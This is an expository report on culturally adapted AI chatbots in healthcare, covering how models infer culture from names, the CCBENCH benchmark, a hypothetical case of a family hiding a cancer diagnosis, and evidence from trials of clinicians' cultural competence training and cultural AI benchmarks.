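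Many clinicians don't use the interview even when their employer wants them to. *Symptom vs context* (Silvius, Antezana and Ghane, 2024) describes a large Dutch mental health service that made an online course, trained coaches for its teams and put the questions into its intake form. Staff used the interview in only 13.2 percent of intakes. Research on the interview can also struggle to recruit participants. *Integrating the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview in the child mental health assessment* (Viksten Assel, Åhlén and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish study that ended early because, after 18 months, it had recruited only 57 of the 248 participants it needed. A chatbot would at least ask its questions every time, though users wouldn't have to answer them.

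A script for questioning patients may also leave the clinician's own assumptions unexamined. *What is culturally informed psychiatry?* (Leseth, 2015) describes a Norwegian therapist who diagnosed an eight-year-old Afghan boy with autism and told his parents which benefits they could now claim. The father came alone to the next appointment, said the hospital's director had written to withdraw the diagnosis, and politely left. The director had written no such letter, and the therapist never heard from the family again. She regarded the refusal as a cultural problem and did not ask why she had expected the parents to accept the diagnosis. *Addressing culture within healthcare settings* (MacKenzie and Hatala, 2019) suggests that such assumptions are hard to notice because doctors absorb medicine's ways of speaking, seeing and ranking people over years of training, and because one's own culture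 may be the hardest to know.

### What a model infers from a name

A chatbot can adapt to an individual by inferring a culture from cues such as a name, by asking, or by waiting until the user states a preference. Many models already infer a culture without being told to.

AI models often know the user's name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, cite OpenAI's finding that the user's name was the most common item in a model's stored memories. To test how models use names, they took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries. They introduced the user by name to GPT-4o-mini and four open models, then asked open-ended questions about food, clothing and traditions. Another model judged whether the top suggestion came from the culture associated with the name, and its judgments matched human labels 91 percent of the time. The researchers also measured how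 often such suggestions appeared when the user gave no name.

Adding a name raised the average share of culture-specific answers from 0.1 to 5 percent for clothing and from 6.1 to 9.8 percent for traditions. For some countries, including Japan, Korea, India and the United States, the effect reached 20 to 35 percent. When a name was common in several countries, the models usually made suggestions from the dominant ones. With the name Maria, 11.5 percent of answers were biased towards Mexico, 9.1 percent towards the United States, 9.0 percent towards Italy and 2.0 percent towards Peru. A Peruvian patient called María would be about six times as likely to get Mexican suggestions as Peruvian ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently.

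Models can often guess ethnicity well from names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that they remain accurate for invented names and for people who registered to vote after the models' training ended. They do better where a group's names are distinctive. But a model that knows someone's ethnicity can still be wrong about what they want. With the 60–40 split used earlier, a system that identified the group correctly nine times in ten would give 58 percent of people the response they prefer, and a perfect one would reach only 60 percent.

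The effect of an identity also depends on how the prompt conveys it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues) compared six identity cues, such as names and explicit statements, across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues generally produced similar results, but the differences were large enough to change conclusions about bias. A developer who tests for stereotyping only by changing names may therefore miss some of it.

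Inferences from names can do more damage when a model is judging someone. *Name of Thrones* reports that models gave East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls, higher status if they had Western first names. The person being judged may never see the conversation, so she may have no chance to correct the inference.

Some inferences about a person are useful, but models don't always act on them. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models used a person's local units of measurement. The models could infer the person's background and identify the customary units, but often didn't use those units unless the prompt led them through the task step by step. They adapted more as the conversation provided more cues.

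A chatbot can reasonably guess which units a user prefers, because a wrong guess does little harm and the user can see it at once. Wrongly guessing that a woman wants her husband involved in her treatment may do much more harm, and she may not realise that the advice would have been different if she had a different name.

### Knowing when to ask

In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue that developers should stop trying to teach models every culture and instead teach them to cope with unfamiliar ones. In *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, Saha points out that nobody knows everything about all cultures, yet people somehow manage.

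Their argument starts from a thought experiment. Pairs of friends, separated on two islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns how each pair talks, then cuts the cable and answers in the missing friends' place. Later, a shipwreck brings a new pair, whose shared history the octopus has never observed. It could deny that the newcomer's friend is there, which would leave the newcomer without service. It could reply in a style it already knows, which would soon seem odd. It could go back to listening at fixed intervals, but it might miss arrivals in between. Saha and colleagues think it should notice that the messages have changed, keep the conversation going and listen until it has learned the new pattern.

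They compare the fixed intervals to fine-tuning a model on cultural data. Such data are always incomplete because cultures change and can be divided ever more finely. Under the definition they use, even dog lovers in Albuquerque have a culture.

Meta-cultural competence has two parts. *Variational awareness* means recognising that the answer to a question differs between cultures. *Explication and negotiation* means telling the user what the system is uncertain about and asking as few questions as possible to get the information it needs.

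Saha and colleagues illustrate variational awareness with the question of which side of the road people drive on. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right. A model should therefore be uncertain when the question names no country, and much less uncertain when it does. They measure this as

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[\hat{H}(C) - \hat{H}(c)\right]$$

where $C$ is a set of countries, $\hat{H}(C)$ is the entropy of the model's answers when the question names no country, and $\hat{H}(c)$ is the entropy when it names country $c$. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model becomes more certain once it knows the country. For driving, the true entropy is 0.92 bits without a country and 0 with one.

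Saha and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 25 questions about everyday customs in China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Naming the United States made the model more certain on average, while naming any of the other four countries made it less certain. For Iran, its certainty rose on only 24 percent of the questions. This was a demonstration with one small model, and larger models may do much better. They did not test whether any model asks good questions, and they call designing and evaluating such questioning an open problem. They think a system that knows nothing else about a user can infer a first guess from culture, which it should revise as it learns more.

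Asking has a cost, since few people would sit through a 23-minute interview to get help with a recipe. A rough rule is to ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the best guess suits the user, $L$ is the harm done by a wrong guess, and $c$ is the burden of answering. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and a badly judged wedding toast costs the user a minute of rewriting. The expected loss is 24 seconds, so the chatbot may as well write the toast and let the user object. If the question is whether to tell relatives about an illness, $L$ is so large that the chatbot should ask even when its guess is right 95 percent of the time. The rule assumes that the user will answer frankly, which is not always true.

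If a model responds only to stated preferences, it doesn't have to guess or pry, and users have the most control over what it assumes about them. But people seldom state their values when they ask about something like a headache, and someone brought up not to contradict experts is especially unlikely to object to unsuitable advice. Users who don't speak up get the model's default answers, which earlier tests found lean towards American and secular values.

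### CCBENCH and people who follow only some norms

In conversation, people often hint at their values without stating them. Varadarajan and colleagues built CCBENCH, the health test mentioned earlier, to find out whether models notice such hints without assuming that everyone from a culture is alike.

Its norms come from Mosaica, a knowledge base that cultural experts wrote after months of interviews and work with the communities. A Gemini model condensed Mosaica's health profiles of Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese culture into 13 to 20 norms each, along with the values behind them, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Many of the norms could have come from a trait list. One Afghan norm is that a person may leave decisions to her husband or father, and one Chinese norm is to avoid appointments on dates containing the number 4.

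Unlike a trait list, however, CCBENCH allows for members who do not follow these norms. The researchers created ten personas for each culture and decided at random whether each persona held each value. These values determined whether the persona followed, avoided or was neutral towards a norm. For example, the norm of leaving decisions to a husband or father rests on two values, family duty and religious observance. A persona with both values follows the norm, a persona with neither avoids it, and a persona with just one is neutral.

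GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier conversations between each persona and an assistant. The persona revealed habits in these conversations but never named a culture. For example, a persona might mention eating halal food, or say "yes" repeatedly just to show that she was listening. The models under test read this history and answered 52 questions based on real posts in health forums. With 60 personas, this made 3,120 interactions.

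For every norm a persona followed or avoided, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how a reply should take it into account. It then judged which recommendations each reply met. The follow rate is the share met for norms the persona follows, and the avoid rate is the share met for norms the persona avoids. When GPT-5.2 itself took the test with the conversation history, its follow rate was 6.5 percent and its avoid rate was 51.7 percent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

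$$\frac{2 \times 0.065 \times 0.517}{0.065 + 0.517} \approx 0.115$$

An ordinary average would be 0.29. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a model can't score well by handling only one kind of persona.

| What GPT-5.2 had to go on | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Share of all checks met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% | 24.8% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 28.7% |
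| Earlier conversations, with instructions to look for cultural cues step by step | 10.3% | 52.5% | 30.7% |
| The persona's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% | 36.1% |

The follow rate is a better test of whether a model adapts than the avoid rate, which Varadarajan and colleagues describe as a measure of resistance to stereotypes. GPT-5.2 met nearly half of the avoid checks before it knew anything about the persona. Advice that never mentions a husband will suit a woman who does not want hers involved, whether or not the model has noticed what she wants. The follow rate was very low until the prompt listed the norms, and even then GPT-5.2 met fewer than a quarter of the follow checks.

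Three of the other models also did worse when given the list of norms instead of the conversations. The avoid rate fell from 45.3 to 39.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 46.0 to 27.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 37.9 to 25.5 percent for a 90-billion-parameter Llama. A model may tend to work a norm into its advice once the prompt mentions it, even if the prompt describes the patient as rejecting it. If so, telling a chatbot more about a patient's culture could make it stereotype her more. The fifth model, Qwen 3.5, often produced long reasoning and no final answer when it had extra context, so its low scores are weak evidence of how it handles culture.

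All these scores should be read with caution. The judge's 62 to 64 percent agreement with human annotators was measured on only 50 replies. The two annotators agreed with each other just 74 percent of the time, so even people often differ over whether a reply suits a persona. The personas are random combinations of values and may not resemble real patients. All five models are now at least a generation old.

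The test may also require too much of an answer. The average Chinese persona follows about eight norms and avoids about eight more. A doctor who tried to cover all of them in one answer about a rash would be hard to understand, and the patient might well feel singled out. Some norms, such as stopping prescribed tablets once symptoms fade, conflict with good medicine. A reply that accommodated that norm without question might make a real patient ill, even if it fit the persona.

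### When the family wants to hide a cancer diagnosis

A community's norms can also conflict with a member's interests, for example when relatives ask doctors not to tell a patient that she has cancer. CCBENCH includes some related norms, such as delivering bad news gently and indirectly, letting elders decide about treatment, and hiding a serious diagnosis from the wider community. But it scores every reply by what the persona wants, so it does not test what a model should do when the family wants something else.

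Imagine a hospital chatbot that explains test results. A biopsy shows that a 70-year-old woman has cancer. Her son uses her account to write that in their culture nobody tells old people such things, and that the family will decide on treatment. The next morning she asks the chatbot what the biopsy showed.

One policy is for the chatbot to defer to the son's account of the norm and give his mother a vague answer. This has some merit, because the belief that every patient should hear everything is itself a cultural norm, and some people feel cared for when their family carries the burden of bad news. But the son's message shows only what he wants. Even if most older people in the community would rather not know, his mother may want to. Speaking for the community may also give him power over her, which is the problem of minorities within minorities. She could agree to chemotherapy without knowing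 what it is for, or lose the chance to put her affairs in order. If she later learned the truth from a leaflet or another chatbot, she would have good reason to distrust this one.

Another policy is to set fixed limits that no norm can override. The hospital could require the chatbot never to lie to a patient about her own health, never to treat a relative's instructions as hers, and never to give relatives her diagnosis without her permission. These rules are predictable, and they protect a patient who can't safely object at home. However, whoever chooses the limits may know little about the community. A stricter rule requiring the chatbot to always disclose a diagnosis would hurt a patient who had deliberately left such matters to her daughter. A ban on lying also leaves open what the chatbot should say instead. "Your doctor will discuss the result with you" is true, but a frightened patient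 may easily take it as bad news.

The hospital could also ask each patient how much she wants to know and who should decide. These need to be separate questions, because a woman who wants every detail may still leave the choice of treatment to her son, and one who wants few details may insist that nobody decides without her. The best time to ask is before the test, because a patient asked afterwards can guess why. If staff routinely ask everyone, no group feels singled out and the questions are less alarming.

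Asking has weaknesses too. Several of CCBENCH's norms describe people who say yes out of politeness, so a patient asked "Is it all right if we speak to your son?" may agree only to be polite. A choice between named options is harder to answer with a polite yes. A patient who says that her husband decides may believe that he should, or she may be afraid of him. In Geneva, a young woman would not speak openly while her sister was interpreting. This problem is worse for a chatbot, which can't tell who is typing or who else is reading the screen. A patient who declines information also can't fully know what she is giving up, because she hasn't seen it. She may change her mind as she gets sicker, so staff have to ask again.

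Even so, asking is the only one of these policies that lets the hospital find out what this particular woman wants. It still needs fixed limits, because her answer is useless if her son can change it from her account. The hospital can still defer to her son, and doing so respects her wishes if she has said privately that she wants him to hear the news and decide.

In the imagined case, nobody asked her before the biopsy how much she wanted to know. The chatbot could tell her that the result is back and that a clinician will call her that day, then pass both messages to the clinician. The wait may frighten her, but it keeps both options open, and she can't unlearn a diagnosis she didn't want to hear. The clinician can then make sure she is alone, except for a professional interpreter if she needs one, and ask how much she would like to know.

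## What healthcare trials of cultural competence training measured and found

A course can teach clinicians to ask a patient how much she wants to know about her illness, but she benefits only if they do it well. Researchers have evaluated cultural competence courses since the 1980s, mostly by questioning the people who took them.

### From the classroom to the patient

Clinician training has to work through several steps to improve patients' health. Suppose a doctor learns that some of her patients take herbal remedies that interfere with blood pressure tablets. She has to think this is worth asking about, ask, and change what she prescribes based on the answer. The new prescription then has to lower the patient's blood pressure. The health gap between groups narrows only if patients in the worse-off group gain more than everyone else.

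| Step | What a study could measure | Where the data usually come from |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether the doctor knows about the remedies | A test or the doctor's self-rating |
| Attitudes | Whether she thinks they are worth asking about | The doctor's self-rating |
| Behaviour | Whether she asks | Self-ratings, observation or patients' reports |
| Care received | Whether the prescription fits the answer | Medical records and patients' reports |
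| Health | The patient's blood pressure | Clinical measurements |
| Disparities | The difference in blood pressure between groups | Clinical measurements from both groups |

Most evaluations measure only clinicians' attitudes or self-reported behaviour. Vella, White and Livingston (2022), in *Does cultural competence training for health professionals impact culturally and linguistically diverse patient outcomes?*, looked for studies from 2010 to early 2021 that reported patient outcomes. Their search returned 7,879 records, many presumably irrelevant, and only five qualified. Some of the five found that patients thought their clinicians were more culturally competent after the training, but none found a significant improvement in patients' health.

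Effects on health are also harder to detect, because each step passes on only part of the effect of the one before. Suppose a course raises knowledge by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores usually spread), and each of the five later steps passes on half. The effect on disparities is then $0.5^5$, or about 0.03 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, a trial needs roughly

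$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

patients in each group. That is 174 patients for an effect of 0.3, but about 16,000 for an effect of 0.03. A trial that finds no change may therefore have been too small to find one. On the other hand, an effect that needs 16,000 patients to show up would not do any of them much good.

### Five randomised trials

The strictest evidence comes from trials that randomly assign clinicians to training. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, searched for such trials up to early 2014 and found five, which it reviewed in *Cultural competence education for health professionals*. Three were from the United States, one from Canada and one from the Netherlands. They involved 337 professionals and 8,400 patients, at least 3,463 of them from cultural or linguistic minorities. All five compared training with no training.

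| Outcome | Patients | Difference with training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes patients who reached their cholesterol target | 2,699 | 2 percentage points fewer | 6 fewer to 2 more |
| Weight loss | 68* | 0.07 standard deviations | −0.41 to 0.55 |
| Attendance at counselling | 28* | 1.53 times as likely | 1.03 to 2.27 |
| Mutual understanding between doctor and patient | 109 | 0.21 standard deviations better | 0.00 to 0.42 |
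| Patients satisfied with the consultation | 109 | 14 percentage points more | 3 fewer to 31 more |
| Patients' ratings of doctors' cultural competence | 68* | 0.11 standard deviations better | −0.63 to 0.85 |
| Clients' opinion of their counsellors | 28* | 1.60 standard deviations better | 1.05 to 2.15 |

*Effective number, after an adjustment for patients who share a clinician or clinic.

The results for cholesterol and weight both count as "no evidence of effect", but only the cholesterol result is evidence that the training did little. Its interval is narrow enough to make a benefit of more than two percentage points unlikely. The interval for weight extends from a moderate effect in one direction to a moderate effect in the other, so it remains unclear whether the training affected weight.

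The clearest gains were found in very small samples. The counselling results, for example, come from the equivalent of 28 Black women in one American study. In its summary for the public, Cochrane says these women were three times more likely to attend, but the figure in its results is about one and a half times. Cochrane rated the overall quality of the evidence as low and drew no general conclusion from it.

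According to NEJM Clinician, a Massachusetts trial of cultural competence training and diabetes care followed 2,699 Black and 4,858 white patients of 124 clinicians. The number of Black patients matches the number in the cholesterol result. If Cochrane counted all of the trial's patients, this one trial supplied about 90 percent of the 8,400. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants had two days of lectures, discussions and community activities, including meetings with Black patients, and physicians joined them for the second day. Before the training, Black and white patients were already getting similar care in areas such as blood sugar testing, so the training may have had little to correct there.

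*Cultural Competence Education for Health Care Professionals*, an AAFP commentary on the review for American family doctors, notes that patients became more engaged in their care after their clinicians were trained in patient-centred communication, while programmes that mainly taught information appeared ineffective. This fits the argument for asking patients instead of learning facts about groups. But the five trials had different patients, lengths and outcomes, so they can't show that the teaching method explains the difference in results.

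None of the five trials measured whether the training caused harm. Tervalon and Murray-García describe a nurse who ignored a patient's pain because of something she had learned on a course. A trial that measured only cholesterol and attendance would not have detected this kind of harm.

### Four practices in California

Thom, Tirado and colleagues (2006), in *Development and evaluation of a cultural competency training curriculum*, traced the effects of training further than most researchers. They recruited 53 primary care doctors at four practices in northern California and 429 of the doctors' patients, all with diabetes or high blood pressure. All the doctors received a report on how their own patients had rated them, and those at two randomly chosen practices also received training.

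The training lasted four and a half hours and combined the two approaches that critics usually contrast. Doctors learned how common diabetes and high blood pressure are in different ethnic groups and heard examples of each group's beliefs. They also practised asking individual patients what they thought had caused their illness, using questions like Kleinman's. They watched a video of a young Asian American doctor having a difficult consultation with an older, traditional Asian man, discussed how she might improve it, and then saw a better version. The last part taught them about working with interpreters, agreeing a treatment plan with the family and finding help in the community.

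Patients reported how often their doctor did each of 13 things the researchers considered culturally competent, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The researchers converted the total to a score from 0 to 100. Six months later, the average score had risen by 3.7 points at the practices with training and by 1.8 at those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Changes in trust, satisfaction, weight, blood pressure and blood sugar were also similar in the two groups. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, rose by 1.7 millimetres of mercury with training and 0.1 without.

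The doctors rated the course highly, giving it an average of 4.45 on a five-point scale for how much it had improved their communication with patients. By these ratings alone, the course would have been considered a success.

Thom and colleagues give good reasons why they might have missed a benefit. The comparison doctors also received feedback, which may have improved their behaviour. Nearly two-thirds of the doctors already spoke some Spanish. Patients saw their doctor fewer than three times on average during the study, and they described the doctor's behaviour in general, so their answers may have reflected visits before the course. Only 26 percent of eligible patients completed every survey. Those who did not respond were more likely to be Asian or to have a first language other than English, and they may have had the most to gain.

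The two groups of patients also differed from the start. Thom and colleagues report that 14.4 percent of patients at the practices with training had a first language other than English, compared with 45.1 percent at the others. Random assignment evens out such differences when there are many practices to assign, but this trial had only four. Statistical adjustment can remove some of the imbalance, but it can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

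### Why 320 patients may count as 65

Patients who share a doctor or a clinic are not independent pieces of evidence. If one doctor is unusually patient, everyone she treats will tend to rate her highly, so asking ten more mostly confirms what the first ten said. A rude receptionist or a good interpreter will likewise tend to affect ratings across a whole clinic.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the value of a sample:

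$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}$$

Here $m$ is the number of patients in each cluster, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between clusters. The ICC is 0 if patients of the same clinic are no more alike than patients of different clinics, and 1 if all patients of the same clinic give the same answer. The effective sample size is the total number of patients divided by the design effect.

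In the California trial, 320 patients completed all the surveys, an average of 80 per practice. Even with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.05, the design effect is $1 + 79 \times 0.05 = 4.95$, so the 320 patients provide about as much information as 65 independent patients. Cochrane's effective sample size of 68 for weight loss appears to come from this trial. Thom and colleagues planned for 175 patients in each group and describe no adjustment for clustering.

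Recruiting more patients at the same practices would hardly have helped. As $m$ grows, the effective number of patients per practice approaches $1/\text{ICC}$, which is 20 when the ICC is 0.05. Four practices therefore give an effective sample of at most 80 patients, even if each enrols thousands. The researchers had a sound reason for assigning whole practices, since trained doctors might otherwise have passed on what they learned to untrained colleagues, but the design needed many more practices.

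Ignoring clustering makes a result look more certain than it is. It can make a difference between two clinics look like a success for the training, or make a trial too small to detect an effect look like solid evidence that the training failed.

### Disparities and harm

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) commissioned a broader review that also included studies without random assignment. Butler, McCreedy and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Cultural Competence To Reduce Health Disparities*, screened over 37,000 records and included 56 studies of care for ethnic minorities, disabled people, and lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. They found none that measured an effect on health disparities, the problem that had justified the training. They seem to have considered the Massachusetts trial, which did compare Black and white patients, only as part of the Cochrane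 review.

An improvement among minority patients does not by itself show that a gap has closed. Suppose 50 percent of Black patients and 70 percent of white patients have their blood pressure under control, and a programme raises the figures to 60 and 80 percent. The gap is still 20 points. A study that followed only the Black patients would report a ten-point gain, which readers could easily mistake for a ten-point reduction in the gap.

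Butler and colleagues also mention two studies in which training led to more stigma or more negative attitudes towards patients, and so may have done harm. Two studies are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that a course can worsen attitudes, so an evaluation is incomplete if it doesn't include checks for harm.

### Newer reviews and fading effects

More recent reviews report many more positive results, but mostly for the early steps of the chain. Of the 21 programmes that Beeston and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 17 improved knowledge, attitudes or self-reported behaviour. Only four studies had a comparison group, and only six followed participants after the course ended. A few found that participants still remembered some of the material three to twelve months later, while others, including the California trial, found no lasting improvement. Without a comparison group,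 higher scores may simply mean that participants had learned which answers score well. Beeston and colleagues add that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

Nikitara, Mba and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Professionals' Cultural Competence in Diabetes Care*, report that gains can fade quickly. After one course for dietitians, the share with good attitudes rose from 83 to 92 percent and the share competent in consultations from 60 to 80 percent, but skills and some other measures had declined two months later. In an Australian programme on Aboriginal culture, participants' attitudes improved immediately after the training, then fell below their starting level. Enthusiasm and behavioural skills also declined over time after a two-day course in Germany.

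Some of the studies in this review report benefits for patients. When pharmacists trained clinicians who treated Asian patients with diabetes, average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, fell from 6.9 to 6.7. Among patients with poor control, it fell from 8.0 to 7.65. Part of this larger fall could have happened without the training, because patients chosen for one high reading tend to have a lower reading next time. A study of a four-week programme for public health nurses provides a better comparison because it had a control group. Migrant women trusted the trained nurses more, and were more satisfied with them, than women in the control group were with their nurses. Nikitara and colleagues rate the evidence for patient outcomes as low-certainty and conclude that lasting improvement requires changes in the organisation as well as training.

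*Impact of educational interventions on the cultural competencies of nurses and students* (Toribio Martínez, Echevarría Pérez and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. This meta-analysis combined the results of nine studies of cultural skills into a single estimated effect of 24.02, with a 95 percent interval from 23.91 to 24.14.

They do not state a unit for this figure. If it is in standard deviations, as in their other analyses, it is too large to be credible, because researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. If it is in questionnaire points, the average means little, because the studies used different questionnaires.

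The studies also disagreed almost as much as studies can. The usual measure of disagreement is

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q}$$

where $k$ is the number of studies and $Q$ measures how widely their results scatter around the combined estimate. If the results differ only by chance, $Q$ is about $k-1$ and $I^2$ is close to 0. Here $I^2$ was 100 percent after rounding, so practically all the scatter reflects real differences between the studies. Such strong disagreement should produce a wide interval. The very narrow one suggests that the calculation ignored the disagreement, even though the researchers say they used a method that allows for it. They also give the test statistic as 411.50 in one place and 4.11 in another.

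Toribio Martínez and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and the shortage of control groups, and they call for studies that measure clinical results. But they still conclude that training is fundamental to better care and greater patient satisfaction. That conclusion does not follow directly from their analyses, which combine results for nurses and students, not patients. Some of the results for nurses were also mixed. In one randomised trial from Taiwan, a course delivered through Facebook raised cultural awareness but did not significantly improve knowledge or skills compared with a control group.

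### What self-rating scales assume

Many of these findings depend on clinicians' ability to judge themselves. *Self-administered instruments to measure cultural competence of health professionals* (2007) covers 32 self-assessments and 13 written exams from studies of training. Researchers had shown only six of the 45 to be both reliable (giving consistent results) and valid (measuring what they are supposed to).

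*Measures of Cultural Competence in Nurses* (Loftin, Hartin and colleagues, 2013) examined 11 scales for nurses and nursing students and found that none measured care from the patient's point of view. On the Cultural Self-Efficacy Scale, one of the oldest and most widely used, nurses rate their confidence on 30 items from "very little" to "quite a lot". Its designers first wrote it for the care of Puerto Rican, African American and Asian patients, and one of its three parts covers knowledge of the cultural patterns of specific ethnic groups. A nurse can therefore get a high score by being confident in a list of supposed Puerto Rican traits.

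The scale has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97 out of 1. Alpha is a common measure of reliability, based on how closely answers to different items correlate. A nurse who overestimates herself on every item also answers consistently, so a high alpha doesn't show whether her confidence is justified.

In 2007, Kumas-Tan and colleagues criticised the assumptions behind ten widely used cultural competence scales. The scales tended to be based on the ideas that culture is something ethnic minorities have, that the clinician is white, and that competence means feeling confident and comfortable. They gave little weight to unequal power, so a clinician could score very highly while working in a clinic that turned away uninsured patients.

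Participants' confidence can rise for reasons unrelated to the care they give. A pleasant course makes difficult encounters seem more familiar, and people who have given up a day for it may want to believe it worked. They also know what answer the organisers hope for. Nikitara and colleagues describe a survey of 183 diabetes nurses in which 88.5 percent felt competent to care for patients from diverse backgrounds, although about 60 percent reported difficulty communicating with them. Most had learned about other cultures from their families (85.8 percent) or from social media (78.7 percent).

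A good course may even lower self-ratings. A doctor who learns that she shouldn't have been using a patient's daughter as an interpreter may rate herself a 3 after previously giving herself a 4. Someone teaching cultural humility would call that lower score progress. Self-ratings can therefore be wrong in either direction, but they are still useful for finding out how a course felt to the people who took it.

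### The case for changing services

Supporters of cultural competence can fairly reply that weak studies don't prove that training fails. Thom and colleagues write that the training's value "remains to be established", and attribute at least part of their result to the short course and the lack of support from the practices. A few hours of teaching rarely change how doctors behave in any area of medicine, so the trials' results may reflect the shortness of the courses more than their cultural content.

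Programmes that change the service itself have somewhat better results. *Interventions to improve cultural competency in healthcare* reports moderate evidence that various programmes improve access to care and clinicians' competence, and weaker evidence that they improve patients' health. According to AHRQ's *Minority Health*, a 2000 review found that professional interpreters reduce disparities in satisfaction, how well patients follow treatment, and outcomes, but found little rigorous research on other techniques. Butler and colleagues excluded programmes that provided only translation, so their finding that no study measured disparities does not contradict the finding on interpreters.

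Diabetes education adapted to a group's language, diet and beliefs also seems to help. A review of 11 randomised trials found short-term improvements in blood sugar control and knowledge, but none of the trials lasted long enough to measure complications. It is harder to tell whether the cultural adaptation itself helped. Butler and colleagues looked at a later review of 33 such trials and found that only one compared adapted education with similar unadapted education. Half compared the lessons with usual care. If patients who attend lessons in Spanish with familiar recipes do better than patients who get no lessons, the benefit may come from the lessons, the language, the recipes or all three.

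Butler and colleagues included 12 studies of other treatments tailored to ethnic minorities, and eight had positive results. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, and some comparisons were unequal. In a programme to help Korean Americans stop smoking, the tailored treatment took 40 minutes and the standard one 10. In a fairer test, with Menominee and other Native American smokers, the tailored programme did no better than the standard one. Both groups had four counselling sessions and twelve weeks of the same drug, but only the tailored sessions addressed tobacco in Native American life.

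The most striking success came from a trial that changed where care took place and who provided it. In 2018, Ronald Victor and colleagues reported on 319 Black men with high blood pressure who were regular customers of 52 Black-owned barbershops in Los Angeles. In some shops, barbers encouraged the men to meet a pharmacist, who came to the shop and prescribed medicine under an agreement with the men's doctors. In the others, barbers encouraged healthier habits and doctor visits. After six months, average systolic blood pressure had fallen by 27.0 millimetres of mercury in the shops with a pharmacist and by 9.3 in the others.

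This trial had about as many patients as the California trial had at its end, but they came from 52 shops instead of four practices. With the same ICC of 0.05, the 319 men would count as about 254 independent patients, compared with about 65 if they had come from four practices. The result is also a measured change in the men's blood pressure, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own competence.

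The trial does not show how much the cultural setting contributed. Men in both groups heard about blood pressure from a barber they knew, so the large difference between the groups came from adding a pharmacist who could prescribe drugs on the spot. The shop may have made the men more willing to trust the pharmacist, or it may have saved them a trip and a wait for an appointment, much as different clinic hours would have helped the Mexican bus driver. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to offer the same pharmacists and drugs somewhere equally convenient but unconnected to the men's community.

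## Testing whether a community-aligned model helps the community

Developers of culturally adapted AI models mostly test them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and seldom measure anything as concrete as the blood pressure readings in the barbershop trial. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 cultural benchmarks and found that most of the prominent ones test either factual knowledge or agreement with the kind of attitudes recorded in surveys. Other tests judge a model's open-ended replies, and a few measure effects on the people who use it.

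| What the test measures | How researchers score it | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a culture | Share of questions answered correctly, often from multiple choices | Whether the model uses the fact when it matters, and only for people it applies to |
| Similarity to survey answers | Distance between the model's answers and a population's | Whether the model's advice reflects those answers, and whether they survive a change of wording |
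| Quality of open replies | Ratings by people or by another model, against set criteria | Whether users would agree with the judges, and whether the reply helps them |
| Effects on users | Difference in what users know, feel or do, compared with users of another system | Whether the effect lasts, and whether some members lose by it |

### What a test of cultural facts measures

Researchers often build fact tests by searching online discussions for statements that a certain group holds a certain belief. Zhou and colleagues argue that this method can only collect stereotypes. Their example is the American Midwest, where people call a fizzy drink "pop" instead of "soda". The dataset would include a comment that Midwesterners say "pop", which expresses a belief about them, but not a Midwesterner's ordinary use of the word. The search therefore misses any habit that nobody finds worth mentioning.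 It also picks up outdated beliefs. People still describe Pittsburghers in terms that once fitted the city's immigrant factory workers, although many residents now work in health care or universities.

A stereotype in this sense may be true, and Zhou and colleagues say such datasets are still useful. But a model that scores 95 percent on one has mainly learned what the people who wrote the text believe about the group. The argument applies less strongly to tests that local people write and check themselves.

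Zhou and colleagues suggest localization, a more modest goal than cultural competence. A developer first decides what the system is for and who will use it, then tests it in that setting. For a healthcare chatbot, they point out, differences in users' medical literacy may matter more than differences in nationality, and are easier to act on.

### Why survey scores are unreliable

A model can come close to a country's survey answers without using any information about the country. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for all countries cluster near the middle of almost every scale. If a model answers 50 out of 100 for every country, it will be 2 points away from a country whose real score is 52 and 35 points away from one whose score is 85. It would seem well aligned with the first country, although it gave the same answer for both.

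Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such scores measure a stable property of a model. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with only a number instead of an option's full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Listing "very important" last instead of first could therefore make a model's views appear to shift from one country's to another's.

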